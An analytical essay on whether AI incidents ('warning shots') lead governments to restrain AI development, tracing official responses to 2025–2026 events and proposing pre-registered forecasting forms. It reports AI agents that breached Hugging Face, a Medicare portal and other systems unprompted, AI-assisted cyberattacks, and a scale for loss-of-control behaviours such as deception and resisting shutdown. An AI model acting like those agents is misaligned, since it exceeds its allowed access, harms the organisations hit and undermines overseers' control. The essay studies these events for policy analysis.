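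The group graded several kinds of event as pass, fail or uncertain on the first seven criteria. A pandemic created with AI's help would be sudden and terrifying, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, just as they still cannot say where the 1918 influenza began. People would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. Armies have adopted AI for choosing targets so gradually that no single moment is likely to shock anyone, and the officers who use it tend to like it. Armed robots controlling a crowd would make a strong impression, but the public might blame the police or the manufacturer.

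The impression a cyberattack makes does not depend on its technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline. They never reached its controls, but the operator shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. The group expects that after a similar attack with AI, governments would mostly buy more AI for defence. Anthropic, another AI developer, has already defended releasing models that hackers can misuse, saying that defenders need the same abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar argument if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say the world urgently needs a better AI to fight pandemics.

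A list like this could sharpen the theory or excuse any failure. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, it would meet all of them only about 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone could blame a failure on an unmet criterion. Several criteria are also vague enough that a person who knew the outcome could grade them to suit it, so a campaigner who first turned to the list after a failure could nearly always find an excuse in it.

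More usefully, the group that drew up the list graded kinds of event before most of them had happened. Its grades imply some definite predictions, for example that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid will lead to spending on defence and not to limits on development. The group would be wrong if strict limits followed such an attack. The campaigner's riskiest prediction would be that an event with high marks on every criterion will lead to limits. If no limits followed such an event, that would count heavily against C, unless the prediction failed because A5 was false.

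The seventh criterion needs the most care, because hostility to AI development is close to the result the theory is supposed to predict. If we infer the hostility from new laws, the criterion is circular. Opinion polls in the week after the incident would measure it independently among voters. Officials' hostility is harder to measure, but they sometimes say in public whether they see an incident as a reason to slow down or to hurry.

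### How sceptics can protect their view

Sceptics can excuse failed predictions too, mostly by dismissing whatever governments do as inadequate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that gain-of-function research around the world "continues largely unfettered". In a footnote they concede that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it, but add that there had been little or no global coordination. That objection is not entirely new, since the sceptics of 2022 had also asked for a global ban. But they had also complained that the government was still funding the research, and the sceptics' conclusion stayed the same when that began to change.

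COVID-19 led governments to negotiate a treaty and revise the international rules on reporting outbreaks. The sceptics can reply that neither would do much to prevent the next pandemic, and they may be right. The treaty is evidence against the forecast that governments will do nothing, but not against the forecast that they will not do enough. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone has good reason to care mainly about the second forecast, but should still say what would be enough, because almost any law could be called inadequate.

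Yudkowsky and Soares's view is also compatible with a weak, harmful or good response to a warning. They say they would not be surprised if humanity responded to a clear warning minimally, unseriously or in a way that backfired. If humanity responded well, by halting the race to build superintelligence, they think this would probably be because people were already starting to worry. A sceptic in the discussion of the 2022 post likewise said that if a warning shot led to success, we must already have been close to succeeding. Popper's complaint about Adler applies here too, unless the sceptics say beforehand how worried people are and how much that worry could achieve by itself.

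People who expect a warning shot to prompt a response can also explain the lack of one by saying it has not come yet. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) says extinction had seemed unlikely partly because politicians and the public would be alarmed enough to act and crack down on the companies. It says society was mostly not waking up after the Hugging Face incident, but still expects that reaction to come. This was reasonable so soon after the event, but without a deadline, the same expectation could be defended in the same way in 2030.

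By the autumn of 2026, people were describing much the same events in opposite ways. In September, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments had mostly responded by debating, drafting and waiting. In October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* described a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" that was hard to keep track of. They could both be right, because a government can open many investigations without limiting what anyone may build.

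## What governments did after AI demonstrations and incidents

We can now compare the forecasts about warning shots with four years of events. Official responses to those events fall into five grades:

- **Attention:** officials discuss the event, or propose measures that they have not adopted.
- **Inquiry:** officials demand documents or testimony, or open an investigation.
- **Voluntary commitment:** companies or agencies agree to something that no law requires.
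- **Binding rule:** a government adopts a law or order that it can enforce.
- **International agreement:** several governments endorse the same text, which may or may not bind them.

The campaigner's prediction P is that binding limits on AI development will follow within two years of a serious accident. A binding duty to publish a safety plan would hardly count, because it limits development very little.

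### From ChatGPT to New Delhi

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments reacted within months, although the release was a capability demonstration and not an accident. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House to have outside experts test their models. By August China had binding rules for public chatbots, mostly about the content they could produce. In October President Biden signed an order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, though CGTN (2026) notes that the order still relied heavily on voluntary commitments. In November governments met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed a declaration with 28 signatories, which, according to MeriTalk, focused heavily on safety. The European Union had been working on an AI Act since 2021, and now added duties for the makers of general-purpose models like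 the one behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

Much of the American response did not last. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that month, he called it a wake-up call for American industry. In February the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A year later, governments meeting in New Delhi issued a declaration that stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the American themes at the meeting.

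The United States had a new government that was more worried about China, and nobody had shown in the meantime that AI was safer than people had feared. DeepSeek's model is a clear case of A3 failing, because American officials saw a powerful AI system and wanted their own companies to build a better one. The fate of Biden's order also shows that P should include how long limits have to last, because a government could impose them in the second year and lift them in the third.

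### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story reached the front pages, but according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the US government's biggest response was one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but hardly anyone in the press or politics reacted.

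In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its improvement at finding them was less certain. By early June Trump had ordered three government bodies to set up a clearinghouse with willing companies to find and fix software flaws, CGTN reported. If Mythos Preview prompted the clearinghouse, it led to better defences rather than a limit on building such models.

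Then, in late July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and the company did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. Both details come from *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former director of the American cybersecurity agency. Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar cases, and a fourth by September. Meta disclosed one in August. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported a case involving Google.

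In September the Australian government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. In November a cyberattack forced some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

The amount of harm does not explain which events officials noticed, since the attacks in Mexico did far more damage than the Hugging Face incident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation mattered, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that the July incidents were important, while little-known security firms reported the details of the Mexican attacks. But Anthropic also publicised the Chinese operation, and governments did little in response. Another possible explanation is that people blamed China for the Chinese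 operation and a criminal for the Mexican attacks, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. This fits all three cases, but it was proposed after the fact and needs to be tested on new ones.

### How officials responded

On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data on the incident. A month later, all the G20 countries, China and Russia included, endorsed a non-binding framework that advised against creating new agencies to regulate AI. At the same meeting they issued G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with what AI could do for productivity and growth.

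Congress discussed AI legislation at length in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

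On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by their boards. The same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. The board would see new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes.

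In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports the government's plans.

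On 30 November Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also links to a report that Singapore has proposed a United Nations convention on the subject.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had written by 4 December. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with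 a Republican backer, and most of it would take effect after 18 months.

In the most recent news about the accord, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the six companies had agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, and they will aim to hold a board review. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

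| Date | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Promises by seven companies to the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| October 2023 | Biden's order on sharing test results | Binding rule, cancelled in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | International agreement, not binding |
| In force from August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding rule on managing risk |
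| From 2025 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding rules on transparency and reporting |
| June 2026 | American clearinghouse for software flaws | Voluntary commitment |
| August 2026 | Letters to OpenAI | Inquiry |
| September 2026 | G20 texts on AI | International agreement, not binding and in favour of light regulation |
| September 2026 | White House accord, with deadlines added in December | Voluntary commitment |
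| October 2026 | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Inquiry |
| November 2026 | Australia's plans | Attention |
| November 2026 | Burnham's call and new Cabinet committee | Attention |
| December 2026 | Three proposals in Congress | Attention |

None of these national responses since July 2026 is a binding rule. American companies promised one president in 2023 that outsiders would test their models, and made much the same promise to another in 2026. The state laws are binding, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, so the Hugging Face incident cannot have caused them.

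The table may understate how much the American government restrains AI. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If officials already decide informally which models companies may release, a list of laws would not include that restraint.

### Did the incidents cause the responses?

The incidents clearly influenced what officials asked for, and the best evidence is the wording of the responses. In the accord, the companies promised that their tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a fair description of what had gone wrong that summer. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, and Senator Andy Kim cited recent incidents when he supported Warner's bill. It is harder to show that officials would have done nothing without the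 incidents.

Some of the activity had begun earlier. A bipartisan bill was already under debate in June, when critics discussed its weaknesses in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Afterwards, the bills demanded more. Hashim and colleagues write that vague statements turned into concrete legal text within a few months, and that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

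The midterm elections of 3 November are a serious rival explanation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Communities across the country also opposed new data centres because of their electricity demand. A president facing an election had good reason to announce safeguards, whatever he thought about AI. If the administration had acted only to win votes in the midterms, it would probably have lost interest afterwards, but it met the companies in December and set dates. It may have had a new political reason by then, since Democrats take control of Congress in January and could bring in stricter rules.

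The incidents may also have had their effect through the elections, if the news frightened voters, who in turn frightened politicians. That would be stronger evidence for the theory that politicians fear angry voters than for C.

Fear of losing jobs probably explains some of the public's hostility to AI, but it is less visible in what officials did. The accord is mostly about audits and security, whereas we would expect measures to protect workers if jobs had been the main concern. Warner argued that Congress had to get safety right first or it might never reach questions about the workforce.

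People inside the industry also asked for restraint. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who backed him. These appeals did not lead to a law, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. The appeals may still have made the voluntary accord easier, because the companies had already said publicly that they wanted some controls.

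Rivalry with China helps explain why the response stopped at promises. Cruz told the Senate that he shared the safety concerns, but he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against hasty laws. He also objected to the powers of Warner's board and wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Political donations may also have mattered. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

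### What moved the British prime minister

Burnham has given the fullest public account of his reasons. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies convinced him that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute warned him in a letter that nobody knows how to make AI models reliably do what their developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his announcement.

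Burnham also cited incidents. He said the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed why security at home mattered, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But his call for an international agreement rested mainly on what experts expected AI to do next. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

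Politicians' own explanations call for some caution. Japan's leaders in 1945 had reasons to attribute their surrender to the atomic bomb, and a prime minister about to lead the G20 has reasons to present himself as acting on expert advice. Burnham's explanation is still useful because it is specific enough to check. We can compare it with the institute's published letter and see whether he acts differently if the institute's assessment changes.

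Burnham responded to the attack with an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The budget had just provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services such as energy and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would mostly bind organisations that hackers might attack, rather than developers of advanced AI. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wants international principles on AI before a dedicated British law.

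### Which assumption failed?

The campaigner can now check the auxiliary assumptions one by one. American officials clearly noticed the July incidents, so A1 held, though it had failed for the Mexican attacks. A4 also held, since a bill was ready in the Senate by the autumn.

A2, the assumption that officials blame AI and not a careless operator, is more doubtful than it first appears. The House subcommittee questioned "the rigor with which OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments", and the attorneys general complained that the company had lacked "reasonable controls". The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law. These officials treated the incident mainly as a company's negligence, which tighter security and an auditor could sensibly address. Someone who blames the technology itself is more likely to want limits on developing it.

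A3 failed in part, because many officials saw both a danger and an opportunity. On the day he signed the accord, Trump launched an AI tool for government services and repeated his support for building data centres quickly. A5 failed in Washington, where one senator's objection stopped Warner's bill and House Speaker Mike Johnson would not commit to any legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that Trump still opposed regulation.

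Because so many of the auxiliary assumptions are doubtful, the American response is weak evidence for or against C. Britain provides a better test. Burnham has said publicly that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", so he is aware of the danger, and a British prime minister can usually get a bill through Parliament. If C is true, we should expect his government to restrain AI development, at least within Britain. If he is still only seeking principles in late 2028, C will be hard to defend. His defenders could correctly reply that a British law would not bind companies in California, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

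### Two readings of the same events

By December 2026 a bill to limit the growth of AI capabilities was before Congress, which people who believe in warning shots can cite as evidence. Sceptics can reply that Congress had passed none of the bills and that the companies were choosing their own auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as the formal adoption of self-regulation. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

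The first test is whether anyone said beforehand what would count as failure. Some campaigners came close. On 16 September a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents called for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits. The accord plainly falls short of that, so they cannot later count it as the response they demanded. But they set no deadline, and they said what the Senate should do without predicting what it would do.

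The former cybersecurity director, a sceptic, came closer to making a forecast. In the Oman Observer in August, the director argued that near misses are easy to dismiss and that governments usually wait for serious harm before they hold hearings, appoint a commission and impose new requirements. Since then, the United States has issued subpoenas and Britain has created a Cabinet committee, although no disaster on that scale has occurred. The director was therefore wrong about how soon officials would inquire, but may still be right about legislation, since no new requirements have been imposed.

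The second test is what each side now adds to its theory. Believers can say that the incidents were too small, which implies that a larger one will produce binding limits. Senator Brian Schatz has said that the Senate should return to Washington if there is a "catastrophic event". Believers can also say that Republicans blocked action, which implies more legislation once Democrats control Congress. To make this testable, they would have to name a date and say whether a bill that Trump vetoes would count as a success.

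Sceptics who call the promises empty should also say what they expect to see. A company could meet every deadline in the accord without anyone auditing a model, so meeting the deadlines is a poor test. It would be more informative if an auditor's findings made a company delay or withdraw a model, because sceptics should consider that very unlikely.

The third test is how surprising the lack of a law is. If we count the Hugging Face incident as a serious accident, P's deadline for it is July 2028. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.50 for C, and put the chance of no binding limits by early December 2026 at 0.95 if C is true and 0.99 if it is false. The probability of C then falls to 0.49. National legislatures rarely pass major laws in under five months, so both sides should have expected no limits by then. If there are still no limits by July 2028, the evidence against C will be stronger.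 Using the earlier figure of 0.33 for the chance that all five auxiliaries hold, the chance of no limits by that date is 0.67 if C is true. If it is 0.95 when C is false, the probability of C falls from 0.50 to 0.41.

The kind of response is more informative than its speed. The group that drew up the eight criteria predicted that governments would mostly answer AI-assisted cyberattacks by buying more AI for defence. Britain's spending, the American clearinghouse and the planned rules for essential services largely fit that prediction. The response to the latest demonstration seems to fit it too. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed discoveries about cryptography, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to encryption standards. The White House said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline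 for external auditor*. Neither response concerned limits on the systems that had made the discoveries. However, the group's prediction leaves out the bills to slow AI development and Burnham's call for human control.

### Which forecasts survive?

Most of the forecasts came in a bold version and a cautious one, and they have done differently.

| Forecast | Version | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
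| A disaster will make governments restrain AI | Research nearly shuts down after a disaster as deadly as COVID-19 | Untested, because no such disaster has happened |
| | Any alarming incident quickly leads to binding limits | Badly damaged by the incidents since November 2025 |
| | Small incidents bring weak measures and large ones bring strong rules | Survives, but only the first half has had a test |
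| Governments will not respond adequately | They will ignore anything short of a disaster | Damaged by the subpoenas, the accord and Burnham's call |
| | They will not do enough | Survives, but its supporters have not said what would be enough |
| A shock helps only if the public is prepared | The public must already see AI as a danger | Open, since nobody has said how much worry is enough |
| Governments can act without a disaster | They will take the danger seriously | Supported, most clearly in Britain |
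| | They will impose binding limits | Open |
| Demonstrations will persuade influential people to support regulation | Any impressive display will do | Damaged by the reaction to DeepSeek |
| | Warnings from trusted experts will do | Some support from Burnham, though he has not yet regulated AI |

The forecast that warning shots would influence companies instead of governments has mixed support. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and it found some. In late September Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day OpenAI launched products designed to let AI act more independently. The companies are evidently taking security more seriously, but they can secure their test environments while building more powerful models as fast as before.

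The third forecast could soon be easier to judge, because the 2026 polls provide a baseline. If a serious incident brings no limits while 73% of Americans distrust the companies' efforts, it will be hard to blame the lack of limits on an unprepared public.

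## How a strategy can be made testable in advance

Believers and sceptics can both cite the events of 2026 as support because neither side wrote down enough beforehand. To settle such a dispute, they would have to agree in advance on what counts as a warning shot and what counts as a response to it, and somebody would have to find out which auxiliary assumptions held. This takes time and can embarrass whoever turns out to be wrong.

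### A form to fill in before the event

A strategist can do most of the work on one page:

1. State the core claim in a sentence and give it a probability.
2. Describe the event that starts the test, without mentioning anyone's response to it.
3. List the auxiliary assumptions. Give each one the probability that it holds if those above it hold, so that it is legitimate to multiply them even when they are connected.
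4. Choose a way to check each assumption that does not depend on the final result.
5. State the predicted result, with a threshold and a deadline.
6. Ask someone who rejects the core claim to forecast the same result.
7. Work out how far each possible outcome should change the probability of the core claim.
8. Date the form and give a copy to someone else.

Suppose the campaigner fills in the form in December 2026. The campaigner chooses Britain over the United States, because a test is most informative where the auxiliary assumptions are likely to hold. In September Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to a report in Chinese by the news agency Xinhua. Britain's foreign secretary told the same meeting that people would get AI's great benefits only if it was regulated.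 All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Line | Entry | Probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Officials who see that AI can do great harm will restrain its development | 0.60 | The rest of the form |
| Event | By the end of 2030, an AI system in Britain does something nobody asked it to do and causes 50 deaths or £1 billion of damage | None needed | Three engineers whom both sides have accepted |
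| A1 | Officials notice | 0.95 | A minister makes a statement to Parliament within two weeks |
| A2 | They blame AI | 0.70 | One reader from each side goes through ministers' statements from the first three months |
| A3 | They see more danger than opportunity | 0.70 | An anonymous survey of MPs and senior officials after three months |
| A4 | A policy is ready | 0.60 | A published draft bill exists on the day of the accident |
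| A5 | Politics does not block it | 0.80 | The government keeps its majority, and no election interrupts the bill |
| P | Within two years of the accident, a law lets a regulator stop the training or release of an AI model, and it stays in force for a year | 0.16 | The text of the law |
| Rival | Officials will want more AI for defence, and will not limit it | 0.05 for P | The same law, and the defence budget |

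The check on A5 is the weakest, because companies could defeat a bill by lobbying members of the governing party.

The probability of 0.16 for P comes from the other lines. The five assumptions multiply to about 0.22. Suppose that limits follow nine times in ten if C and all five assumptions are true (the list may have missed something), and one time in twenty otherwise. If C is true, the chance of limits is

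0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24.

If C is false, the probability is 0.05. Since the campaigner gives C a probability of 0.60, the overall forecast is 0.16. A campaigner who has been telling donors that an accident will bring limits may be reluctant to record such a low forecast.

The next table shows what the campaigner should believe about C after each possible outcome.

| | All five assumptions held | At least one failed |
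|---|---|---|
| Limits | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| No limits | 0.14 | 0.60 |

If nobody checks the assumptions, a failure lowers C only from 0.60 to 0.55, so the campaigner needs those checks to learn much from a failure.

The rival should also predict something the campaigner does not expect, such as another £500 million for AI in defence within a year. Tetlock and colleagues recommend "reputational bets", in which opposing camps agree, before anyone has seen the data, how much a result will change their confidence.

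### Questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a more ambitious version of this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that estimate. These events form a tree, in which each branch shows how much more or less likely extinction becomes if the event happens. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions.

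They then ranked a selection of the questions by how much, on average, the answer would change a person's estimate. A question about a shocking event ranks low if the event will almost certainly never happen. Eight superforecasters found the questions about 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The comparison favors the method because the websites were not trying to score well on this measure, but it suggests that people rarely write informative questions without trying to.

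One question about a warning shot was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election. This is a good definition because it does not mention how anyone responds. Five worried experts gave the event a 37% chance on average and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely.

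That result is awkward for people who hope that warning shots will make the world safer, because these experts apparently expected the event to reveal more danger than the response would remove. But only four to six experts answered each question, so one unusual answer could shift an average a long way. The sceptical superforecasters, for example, thought on average that the event would make extinction 13 times as likely, but nearly all of that increase came from one person, whose estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 10%. In the eight-week debate that the institute ran in 2023, the worried group expected the risk to fall after warning shots that caused many deaths or great damage.

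Another question came closer to testing the campaigner's claim. It asked whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Because the question combined the disaster and the response, a "no" could mean either that there was no such disaster or that there was one and the response noticeably reduced the risk. It would be better to ask about the disaster and the response separately.

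The institute hopes to check from 2030 whether people change their minds as they said they would. But two of seven superforecasters raised their estimated probability of extinction about fourfold between surveys, before the outcome of any question was known. A strategist should record the probability of the core claim again shortly before the result is due. Otherwise, they might attribute an earlier change of mind to the result.

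The method takes a lot of work. The researchers found that experts were willing to suggest questions but much less willing to make forecasts, and recommended writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened some of the questions to the public, which is an easier way to collect forecasts.

### Where to put the threshold

Under one proposal, a warning shot counts as convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterward. This is circular as a definition but useful as a threshold for the response, because it separates what officials want from what a legislature manages to pass. Someone would still have to list the policymakers, survey them before and after the event, and decide whether "stop" includes a six-month pause. The survey for A3 on the campaigner's form is a milder version of this test.

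Some people who worry about AI suggest describing a planned demonstration in advance to the officials it is meant for, and asking them to agree that something must be done if it succeeds. If it then succeeded and an official who had agreed did nothing, although nothing prevented them from acting, that would be strong evidence against C.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also sets thresholds, in this case for AI systems, using a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which use it to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and defines six levels of danger from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people are using. Level 3 can apply when two or more of the behaviours occur together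 in the same system. The description of Level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm, and three or more of the behaviours in a single case.

The incidents of summer 2026 tested the scale within months. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, where all three work, reported a "concerning convergence" of five of the seven behaviours and rated the incidents at Level 2. A reader of the February criteria might have expected Level 3 or 4. The lower rating may have been justified, since the five behaviours were spread over several incidents, some of which began as tests. But the written criteria do not specify how to count a test that escapes onto the internet, or whether a case must meet every condition listed for Level 4. Because of these gaps, two careful people could rate the same incident two levels apart.

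The institute says in a Q&A that the scale's levels can help policymakers decide when to intervene, but the scale does not tie any level to a particular action. If a government announced in advance that it would suspend new releases at Level 3, the campaigner could check whether it did.

It would also help if governments and companies recorded incidents in the same way. At the Security Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid reporting and classification (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

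### Who grades the prediction?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a deepfake or an attack by an AI agent would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Before the prediction was graded, *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, an essay on the report's website, explained that only an urgent session in response to a specific attack would count. A scheduled debate would not be enough, and the essay noted that the Security Council had already held one on AI in September 2025.

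On 23 September 2026, during the UN's annual gathering of leaders, the Council met again to discuss AI. France, the Council's president that month, had organised the meeting. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed the members, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the forecast "Partial", but noted that nobody had shown that an attack triggered an emergency debate.

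By the essay's own standard, the forecast had missed. The report counted two hits, five partials and three misses for the year, which is 45% with half credit for partials. Regrading this forecast as a miss would lower the score only to 40%. To its credit, the report has published all 69 of its grades since 2018, which lets outsiders notice a generous one. But even people who write down a clear standard may relax it when they mark their own work. The campaigner should define any partial credit beforehand and let someone else do the grading.

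### What happened when entrepreneurs tried it

The closest experimental evidence comes from small businesses. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. One was the original trial of 116 Italian start-ups, first reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*.

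In each trial, both groups had the same number of training sessions with the same instructors and learned the same tools, such as customer interviews and surveys. The control group could use these tools however they liked. The instructors taught the other group to write down a theory of why their business would succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them. One London entrepreneur, who sold electronics, theorized that customers do not understand technology and only want their problem solved. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others just as products, and the ones advertised as solutions sold much better.

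Research assistants then phoned the firms about once a month for up to 16 months. Overall, 34% of the firms gave up their idea. Firms with the scientific training were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give it up, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to what they sold or whom they sold it to, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. They earned about €7,000 more on average, but many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few firms could account for much of that difference.

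The original trial found that the training led to more radical changes overall, but the three later trials did not confirm this. Camuffo and colleagues now suggest that the training makes people search more efficiently and doubt their ideas more, so they change direction once or twice and then commit or stop. They worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so by the standards they teach, it needs to be tested in a new trial.

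It is also hard to know whether the firms gave up the right ideas, because nobody can observe what an abandoned business would have earned. However, an analysis of 382 entrepreneurs in two trials linked the extra closures to better judgement of what the projects were worth.

The lesson is weaker for politics than for business. An entrepreneur can learn within weeks whether memory cards sell, and customers do not usually try to make the theory fail. The entrepreneurs also discussed their hypotheses with an instructor and a small class, so the trials did not test what happens when people announce in public what would count as failure. But a campaigner could still use the method to test a single assumption. For A3, this could mean showing a capability demonstration to randomly chosen parliamentary staff, giving the others an ordinary briefing, and asking both groups anonymously whether they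 want AI limited or want more of it.

### The price of committing in advance

Opponents can exploit a published failure condition. If AI companies know that the campaign will close unless a law passes within two years, they only have to delay the law until then. Officials could also pass a law that meets the wording but changes nothing. To avoid this, the campaigner can leave a sealed copy of the form with a university or a lawyer, who opens it at the deadline. The keeper should also record how many forms the campaigner has deposited, because a campaigner who wrote several could reveal only the most flattering. Secrecy also helps because people who fear embarrassment may refuse to make forecasts at all. Tetlock had to promise experts anonymity before they would take part in his original study.

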